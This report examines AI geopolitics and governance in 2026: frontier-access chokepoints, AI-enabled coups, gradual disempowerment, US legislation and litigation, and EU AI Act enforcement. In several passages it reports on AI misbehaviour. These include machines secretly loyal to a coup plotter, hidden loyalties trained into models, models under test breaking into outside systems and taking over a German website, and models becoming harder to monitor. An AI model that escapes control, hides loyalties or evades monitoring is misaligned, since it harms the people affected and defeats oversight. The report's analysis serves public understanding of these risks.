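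In Chokepoint World the hospital can manage, since summarising records does not require the newest model. The operator is in serious trouble because a hostile state with a stronger model could find flaws that the operator cannot see, and the gap widens each month, though criminals who rely on open models have no better tools than the operator does. Britain might persuade Washington to restore access for British intelligence agencies but not get it for the operator. That would protect part of the state but leave much of the country's infrastructure, which private companies run, with weaker tools.

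Judging by what happened in June, Britain's testing institute would be of limited help in the negotiation. It could do more at home by measuring the premium for each task, so that ministers notice early if the country is moving from one scenario to the other. These measurements and the tested fallback are worth having in either scenario. Whether Britain also needs something to bargain with depends on what the measurements show.

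### Is a state without frontier access still sovereign?

Some people draw the stronger conclusion from this dependence that a state without frontier access is no longer sovereign. The best argument for it concerns security. Leicht has described a possible world in which countries need near-frontier abilities to defend against AI-powered aggression, while the states that have those abilities guard them. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* goes further and treats access to AI capabilities as the single factor that overwhelmingly decides geopolitical outcomes, especially once AI automates most AI research and the leader's advantage keeps growing.

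The claim is wrong as a description of 2026. In the usual legal sense, a sovereign state has final authority over its own territory, and no government lost that in June. Parliaments kept passing laws and courts kept enforcing them. Many states rely on foreign fighter aircraft or satellite navigation, and few people would say they are no longer sovereign. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a more modest goal that a growing number of countries share: control over how AI is built, deployed and governed within their borders. A country can have some of this control without having all of it.

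The claim becomes more plausible if a state cannot perform a basic function, such as defending its power grid, without a model that another government can withdraw. Even then, it would hold only if no adequate substitute arrived in time to prevent serious damage. These conditions fit Chokepoint World fairly well and the other three scenarios much less well.

The most practical reason for doubt is that a country that loses access can run open-weight models at home. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, finds that countries in the Global South also have new choices of supplier as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. But a country that replaces an American service with Chinese weights still depends on a foreign developer for the next version. And if American companies learn to prevent distillation, as in Chokepoint World, open models could fall further behind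 when access matters most.

Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects the premise that frontier models are the core of all economic value. She thinks Europe would deepen its dependence by offering American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in exchange for access. Her objection is strong for industrial uses, where Europe has the data and engineering skill and an older model may be good enough, but weaker for cyber defence, where the opponent may have the newest model.

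American companies also have a lot to lose from cut-offs. Through a partnership with Anthropic, the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services will give 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries access to Claude. Forethought, a research group, argues that the more middle powers use frontier AI, the more the companies lose by cutting them off. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that Washington will erode international trust in American technology if it oversteps in its dealings with AI developers. Foreign buyers who fear another cut-off like the one in June have a reason to keep a second supplier.

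This commercial pressure affects the companies more directly than the government, which gave the order in June and did not bear most of the cost. It is also unclear how much foreign customers contributed to the reversal, because Americans had lost Fable 5 too and wanted it back. A future order may not affect both groups. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of AI users. Once a developer can reliably distinguish foreigners from Americans, it can obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, and Washington will face less domestic pressure to withdraw it.

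## How advanced AI could weaken democratic government, and which institutions can prevent it

A country's secure access to frontier models does not protect its democracy and could make abuses of power easier, because a leader with capable AI needs fewer people to cooperate. Researchers have described three dangers: a small group could seize power, citizens could gradually lose their influence over the state, and private developers could gain powers that no electorate gave them.

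### A small group seizes power

People who take over a country have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need. Davidson explained their reasoning in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), starting with how coups work today. In a military coup, part of the army takes power all at once, while in an executive coup, an elected leader removes the limits on the office one by one, as in Venezuela.

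Coup plotters don't need the support of most of the army. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which Davidson relies on, explains that soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a coup succeeds once they believe that everyone else has accepted it. This is why plotters rush to capture radio stations. In mature democracies, soldiers expect one another to uphold the constitution, and military coups are very rare. Executive coups are a greater worry, but even a leader attempting one has to keep giving supporters reasons to go along.

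The argument that AI could help a small group seize power has three premises: AI becomes good enough to do the work of soldiers, police and officials; whoever deploys it can make it loyal to one person or group instead of to the law; and nobody else can stop them in time. Davidson imagines a period of tension with China in which the US military rushes to deploy robots, and the president insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, as weapons always have. He thinks this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. The plotters might succeed even if only a tenth of the machines were secretly loyal to them, as long as the rest did nothing during the crisis.

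Other people could use powerful AI to expose or resist the plot, but that would help most before the robots are in service. Afterwards, a court with an excellent AI adviser would still have no way to make an army obey it. The plan in Davidson's scenario is also so simple that the president doesn't need a better strategist than everyone else. Opponents may not have equally capable models anyway. The US government already gets access to new frontier models up to 30 days before the public does, though a lead that short probably wouldn't make much difference.

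A leader might also hesitate to trust an army of machines that could malfunction or pursue goals of their own. Davidson replies that a leader only has to believe the machines are loyal. If that belief is wrong, the coup could still succeed and the machines could then take power from the leader.

Officials may be easier than soldiers to replace with AI, since their work needs no new hardware. A government that wanted to search tax records for its critics used to need clerks, and any of them could refuse or call a journalist.

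### Citizens gradually lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how advanced AI could weaken democratic government without anyone plotting to do so. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and motivated armies encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff their security forces.

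Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will come to do most economic and administrative work better than people do, that states will raise much of their revenue from it, and that any company or government that holds back will lose out to competitors. Elections would continue, but a government would lose much less by ignoring voters than it does today. They compare this to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people.

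*Position* (2026), a paper on the economic risks of AI, makes the same comparison with oil states. It argues that governments should pass a "token tax" on AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway is a counterexample, since it has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that countries should strengthen theirs before AI revenue becomes important. However, the proposed tax would give the state an income that depends less on its people's work, which could weaken its incentive to look after them.

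The main objection to such scenarios is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes them for showing a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the slide, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies.

Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance, but argue that it could move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from the companies but makes them dependent on the state. The companies can also spend their profits on politics, and police with better surveillance could stop protests before they grow. These reasons show that resistance might fail, but not that it will. Jedlička's objection seems strongest for the early years, when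 employers still need most people to work.

The argument also leaves out that AI would still have owners even if it did all the work. The same pressures may be more likely to concentrate power in a few people than to leave nobody in control.

### Private developers hold power nobody voted for

A frontier developer decides who may use its models and for what purposes. If only a few companies have the best models, and important institutions cannot manage without them, those decisions start to resemble public policy, but voters cannot remove the people who make them. In the extreme case Davidson describes, a company uses its own systems to take control of a country.

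Defence companies have built powerful weapons for generations, and Davidson knows of none that used them to stage a coup. He says this is because the weapons need soldiers, whom the state trains, and because several suppliers would have to conspire. AI could remove both protections if weapons no longer need crews and one to three companies build the systems that run them. Davidson admits that a coup by a company is more speculative than an executive coup. The nearest precedents he can find are American companies in very poor countries, such as the fruit company behind a coup in a "banana republic". That history is more worrying for small states than for the United States.

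The more ordinary objection, that governments can already overrule companies, holds only for the state where a company is based. The US government, for example, made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

### Legislation

Laws could guard against all three dangers, because a legislature can set limits before anyone depends on a system. It can require military AI to refuse plainly illegal orders, decide how to tax AI profits, or make developers disclose what they know about their models. A law can fail if it is passed too late or doesn't cover the harm that matters.

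California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, mainly addresses private power by requiring developers to disclose more. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for large developers.

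The law does little about the other two dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition leaves out a slow loss of influence and a bloodless coup, and it also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

Congress has considered *preemption*, which would replace such state laws with a national one. On 4 June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft in the House. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that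 would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws. It was one of dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development*). Neither draft had become law by early December.

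The case for a single national law is fairly good. Companies would face one set of rules instead of fifty, and federal auditors could examine things state agencies can't, such as classified military uses. But Congress might freeze state laws first and then enforce its own weakly, leaving no state free to fill the gap. A three-year freeze is also very long when the best models change every few months.

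A power to block models would check private developers, but it would also give the government a new way to pressure them. A president could use it to punish a company that refused to help with something illegal. Whether the power protects democracy depends on who can review a decision to block a model, and how quickly.

### Procurement terms and the courts

Governments buy most of their AI from companies, so contracts can limit how officials use it. A supplier that refuses to let its model run autonomous weapons or monitor the population can make a seizure of power harder. But such a refusal also lets a private company decide what an elected government may do. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised both issues.

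Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. On 3 March he declared its products a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered their removal within 180 days.

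Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which the Pentagon had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. The restrictions also cover defence contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further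 review.

The Pentagon's best argument is that Congress and the courts should decide what the military may do, and that voters never chose Anthropic's managers. But "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and Davidson's example of the robot army suggests that the law has gaps where AI replaces people. Until Congress fills them, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles left, though a weak one, because the government can turn to a supplier that agrees to its terms. A statute against the same two uses would bind every supplier and carry the voters' authority.

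In this case, the courts gave a company a public hearing against the military, and one judge ruled that the government had acted illegally. But courts usually defer to the executive on national security, and they rule after it has acted. The deadline for removing Claude fell on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled. Courts can help against a slow executive coup only while officials obey their rulings. They can do even less about a gradual loss of influence, which may involve no illegal act.

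### Control of military and police use

The most direct protection against a seizure of power is to ensure that some people can still refuse orders. A legislature can require that named officers authorise the use of force, that no single office control all the machines that carry it out, and that outside inspectors test whose orders those machines follow. Human refusal still works in the United States, and Davidson mentions the friction President Trump met when he wanted the military's help in deterring protests.

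Such controls usually fail because of secrecy. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced how governments built and used six AI systems under political regimes ranging from the American to the Chinese. Systems under central executive direction, particularly in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. In more scattered systems, so many people shared responsibility that it was hard to hold anyone to account. Features that support authoritarian rule appeared in democracies as well as autocracies. Six cases can't establish how common the problem is, but they suggest that democracy offers little protection if nobody inspects the security services. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, democracy and human rights leaves a similar gap in international law by letting governments exempt national security.

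### Whistleblowers

Probably only a few people would know about a hidden loyalty built into a model, so outsiders might never learn of it unless one of them spoke up. Protecting whistleblowers guards against both secret plots and a company's abuse of its position. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and it requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

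The protection covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found something alarming might not qualify. An employee who learned that a model secretly favoured one politician would also have to connect it to the law's narrow definition of catastrophe. And if AI systems take over most of the work in laboratories and ministries, fewer people will be there to notice wrongdoing.

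### Elections and the 2026 midterms

Elections allow voters to remove a leader who is dismantling democracy, or legislators who let companies do as they like. Elections are less effective against gradual disempowerment, in which people still vote but the government needs them less. The November 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which AI was a major issue. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about AI data centres helped shape key races.

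AI companies and their investors had tried to influence the result through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning. Across the twelve races, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

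These figures are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because they combine two industries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The largest network, Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive or investors in the company, still had $34 million left. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, thinks such groups changed tactics after seeing how unpopular AI was with voters of both parties. Even so, Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, found that most of the Republicans these groups backed lost.

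The industry's money may have mattered more in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. The two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on these races, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. He lost in June. The spending may not have caused his defeat, and Bores himself thinks it drew attention to AI as an issue. But it may still discourage other legislators from pursuing similar bills.

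The result fits Jedlička's expectation that people will organise against AI long before it makes them powerless. But they organised mostly against data centres. A voter who opposes one near home may have no view on military robots or secret loyalties, and candidates had little reason to campaign on those issues.

### Are democracies too slow?

Critics often say that democracies cannot keep up with AI. The American record is more uneven than that.

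| Decision | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release, 9 June 2026 | Order, 12 June | 3 days |
| Withdrawal of that order | 12 June 2026 | 30 June | 18 days |
| Appeals ruling on Anthropic's designation | 3 March 2026 | 25 September | Nearly 7 months |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | In force January 2026 | About a year |
| House draft on overriding state laws | 4 June 2026 | No law by 5 December | 6 months so far |

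Legislatures are slow compared with AI development, and so, to a lesser extent, are courts. Anthropic went from a preview of Mythos to its successor in about two months, much faster than Congress can pass a contested bill. California needed more than one attempt to pass a law on advanced AI because its governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024.

But the executive acted within days in June, so democracies can move quickly. The bigger problem is that the quick decisions come from the branch that the other checks are supposed to restrain. Giving the executive more emergency powers in response to AI would speed up government but also make an executive coup easier.

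Legislatures can make up for some of this by writing rules that don't need constant updating. Unlike a compute threshold, a rule that a human officer must authorise the use of force, or that a court must confirm an emergency order within two weeks, would work just as well for the next generation of models. But such rules would have to be in place before an emergency.

### What a smaller democracy can protect

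A country like New Zealand can use most of these checks without anyone else's permission. Its parliament decides what the police and army may do with AI, wherever the model comes from. Parliament can also require that a human make the decision before anyone is arrested or has their benefits cut, and that contracts with AI suppliers keep records in the country and let auditors read them. Courts can overturn decisions that no official can explain. The government can protect civil servants who report abuses, and keep enough trained staff to run essential services if a model fails or becomes unavailable.

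New Zealand has much less control over an AI system that a company trains and runs abroad than over one trained and run at home. Its inspectors can test the model's answers, but they cannot see how the developer trained it or be sure that it has no hidden loyalty. The developer can also change the model overnight. New Zealand's whistleblower law doesn't protect an engineer in San Francisco, and its voters have no influence on an American bill that decides what developers must disclose. If the police, the tax office and the army all rely on the same foreign model, one hidden fault could affect all three. Using different suppliers reduces that danger. Running an open-weight model at home prevents sudden changes and keeps the records under local control, but it doesn't remove anything the developer trained into the model.

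Automation could also strain public budgets. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this effect in the European Union. In its main scenario, output rises by 12%, but deficits still grow because income shifts from wages to capital, which governments tax less. Automating more public services increases deficits further in all but two member states. If foreign investors own all the new capital, their income from it avoids consumption tax and, where capital tax is based on residence, capital tax as well. The model leaves out job losses, which would probably add to the pressure on budgets.

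A country whose AI profits go abroad would differ from an oil state, which collects the oil money. It would still depend on its own taxpayers, so they would keep some influence over it, but it would have less to spend on schools, courts and inspectors. It could tax the use of AI within its borders, where its law applies, instead of the profits. A large market could probably do that without losing service, but the developer might stop selling in a small one.

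## How the European Union regulates frontier models

Unlike New Zealand, the European Union has a large market, with about 450 million people. Its AI Act, which is aimed partly at companies that train frontier models elsewhere, entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models. The Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces that chapter itself through its AI Office.

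### Which models the Act covers

The duties fall on *providers*, meaning companies that develop a model and put it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are headquartered. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's model rarely becomes a provider, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it becomes one when its changes take more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

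It is often hard to tell whether a model counts as general-purpose. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines look for training compute of at least 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. These criteria are only a guide. A weather model could use that much compute and still fall outside the definition because it does only one job.

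The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, describes this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely, harming public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also classify a model this way by decision, whatever its compute. A provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

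A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. Notice can come this early because developers plan training runs and reserve compute well in advance, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model while its developer can still change it, but the provider doesn't need a licence to train or sell the model.

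### What providers must do

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give usable information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

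Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

The Act lets the provider make the first judgement about which risks are acceptable, and the Commission can then challenge it. It sets no fixed safety threshold, such as a maximum probability that a model will help someone build a weapon. Rules of this kind can remain workable when technology changes rapidly, but they give a lot of discretion to the provider, which knows more about the model than the Commission does.

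### How the Code of Practice turns duties into measures

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to make these duties more specific, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The three measures in the transparency chapter mostly concern what a provider must document and who may see the documentation. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

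A company that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework describing how it will judge risks and what would make it stop or add safeguards. For each model it then examines four named dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model against that level and send the AI Office a report with its reasons for releasing the model. In most cases outside evaluators must also test the model.

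The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A regulator can prove a missed deadline much more easily than an "undue" delay.

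Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI were among the signatories on the Commission's first list in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list.

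Companies that didn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that they meet its requirements. In practice they may end up doing much the same things as the signatories. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. His law firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has seen the requests directly. Signing has one modest legal benefit, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

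### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission's powers become more severe from one step to the next.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | It must state the legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint experts to do so | The answers were insufficient, or it suspects a systemic risk |
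| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Make the provider fix its documentation or reduce a risk | An order to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Limit the model's availability in the EU or remove it | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider can answer the findings first and go to court afterwards |

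The first step is stronger than it looks because the Commission can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. It can do so even if the company has broken no safety rule.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request a model's weights and source code, the servers that run it, and any level of access that the provider's own employees have when it evaluates the model. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company doesn't learn which weaknesses the testers are looking for. Developers normally give outside testers much less access. These powers could also conflict with American law. If the US government repeated its June order during an evaluation, a US company might be unable to comply with both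 governments.

Before the Commission orders a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after a worrying evaluation. Oddly, the clause on restricting or withdrawing a model doesn't mention an evaluation. A court would probably still expect strong evidence before accepting the harsher measure.

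Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on the developer's servers, since the developer can switch off European access. It is much less effective for an open-weight model, because the Commission could only stop the provider from distributing more copies within the EU.

In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act. Before fining a provider, the Commission opens proceedings, sends its preliminary findings and gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider can also see much of the Commission's evidence.

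### What complying, paying and leaving would cost

A provider with $50 billion in annual turnover can be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 3% of its turnover. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The 3% limit is moderate by the Act's standards, since a company that uses AI for a banned practice can be fined up to 7%.

Whether $1.5 billion is enough to change behaviour depends on the alternatives. The table compares these alternatives for the same provider, using invented but plausible figures for staff, European sales and margins.

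| Choice | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 200 employees at $500,000 each | $100 million a year |
| Break the rules and pay the maximum | 3% of $50 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Leave the EU | 15% of sales come from the EU, and 40% of that is left after the cost of serving customers | $3 billion a year |

On these figures, complying is cheaper than ignoring the law if the company thinks it has more than a one in fifteen chance of receiving the maximum fine. Leaving the EU market is the worst choice, because the company would lose twice the maximum fine every year. A ban on all its models would cost as much as the maximum fine after six months, so the power to restrict a model is probably the stronger threat.

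The answer changes for a company with little European business, because the fine depends on worldwide turnover. At the same margin, a provider that makes less than 7.5% of its sales in the EU would lose less in a year by leaving than by paying the maximum fine, so it might reasonably leave if it expected repeated fines. The calculation supports Leicht's view that this kind of influence depends on how much companies earn in a market.

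Delaying a release may also cost a developer more than the compliance paperwork. If a new model brings in a quarter of the company's European margin, a seven-week delay costs about as much as the whole compliance team does in a year. A developer therefore has a reason to release a model in the United States first, which it could do legally but which would leave European users waiting.

The largest developers show signs of wanting to stay in the EU. ChatGPT has passed 45 million monthly users there, about a tenth of the population, and so falls under the strictest tier of a separate law on online platforms. OpenAI responded by preparing to meet the extra requirements, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

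### The first four months of enforcement

The EU's rules on AI models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 and relied on companies' goodwill before then. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that in May Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic about Mythos and request access for the EU. By 10 September, according to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new powers may have helped secure this access, though the companies could also have agreed for their own reasons.

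The AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers on 24 August. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency, and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions about their additional duties. According to an Agence Europe report that Cornelißen cites, the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, so the first round seems to have been partly meant to find out who was ignoring the law.

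The Commission soon gave more attention to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where models under test had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. In September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents took over a German-language website. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, spoke of "many losses of control recently", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). He would not say when the report had arrived, which matters because OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the takeover weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. On 11 September he told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

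In October, the AI Office formally requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

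The Commission may next open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that these could open that month or be delayed until January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Four months is slow compared with the three days the US government took in June to order two models withdrawn, but not for a European investigation of a large company. The European procedure also gives companies reasons and a chance to reply, which Anthropic did not get from the US government. The harder test will be whether the Commission uses its urgent powers if a model on the European market turns out to be dangerous.

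### Whether the Act covers models still under test

The investigations could fail because of an exemption in the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The summer's break-ins happened during tests, and lawyers told Euronews that the exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

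The Commission can reasonably reply that some of the Act's duties apply before a model is released. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The word "development" would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

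The lawyers can answer that the duty applies only to a provider of a model with systemic risk, and that a prototype doesn't legally count as a general-purpose model until it is on the market. On that reading, "development" would cover risks that a finished model carries from training, such as a hidden flaw, but not an accident in the laboratory. This seems the more natural reading of the definition for an unreleased model, though it defeats much of the rule's purpose.

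The Commission's case is stronger if a model was already on sale. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the July break-in was Sol, which she calls a flagship. If Europeans could already use Sol, OpenAI could hardly call it a prototype, and the ordinary duties would apply to further tests on it.

The outcome matters beyond these two cases because developers now use their strongest models internally before release. A model that escapes from a test can do damage in Europe even if it has never had a European customer. If the exemption covers such models, a market state cannot use the Act to regulate them, and the EU would have to amend it or rely on the host state.

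### Who checks the answers

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan. More than 30 providers received requests in the first round, so the unit had about one evaluator per company. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, reported in July that the office was adding 38 people and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An engineer in San Francisco could now send the office evidence it would otherwise never find, though she would risk her job.

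Outside experts can make up part of the shortage. In June the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 specialists (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), and it can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model. When it hires other evaluators, it has to consider whether they worked for any provider during the previous year. This safeguard is sensible, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working for the companies that make them.

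With so few staff, the AI Office has to start with providers' own accounts. Each provider calculates its own training compute, runs most of the tests and reports the results. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other civil society groups call for the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute. Outsiders can't easily check these claims now. Kaplan wrote in his December disclosure that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models had usually been too high.

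Fines for misleading answers encourage companies to be honest only if the Commission might catch them. A small staff could achieve more by checking a few claims thoroughly and unpredictably, as tax authorities do, than by reading every report with equal care. Even when it has the evidence, the Commission may hesitate to impose a fine because of the likely reaction in Washington. McNeil notes that large European fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump.

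### The postponed rules

The Commission regulates frontier models itself, so national authorities have a smaller part in that than in enforcing the rest of the Act. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that supervise AI products and uses, and many missed the deadline. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's AI system will need help from one of these authorities, and the quality of supervision could vary widely between countries.

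The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, also delayed the main rules they are meant to enforce. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Commission justified the change by citing problems that companies and authorities had raised during consultations in 2025. The technical standards for how to comply were late, so punishing companies from August 2026 would arguably have been unreasonable. The amendments loosened the law but also added a ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent, which applies from December 2026.

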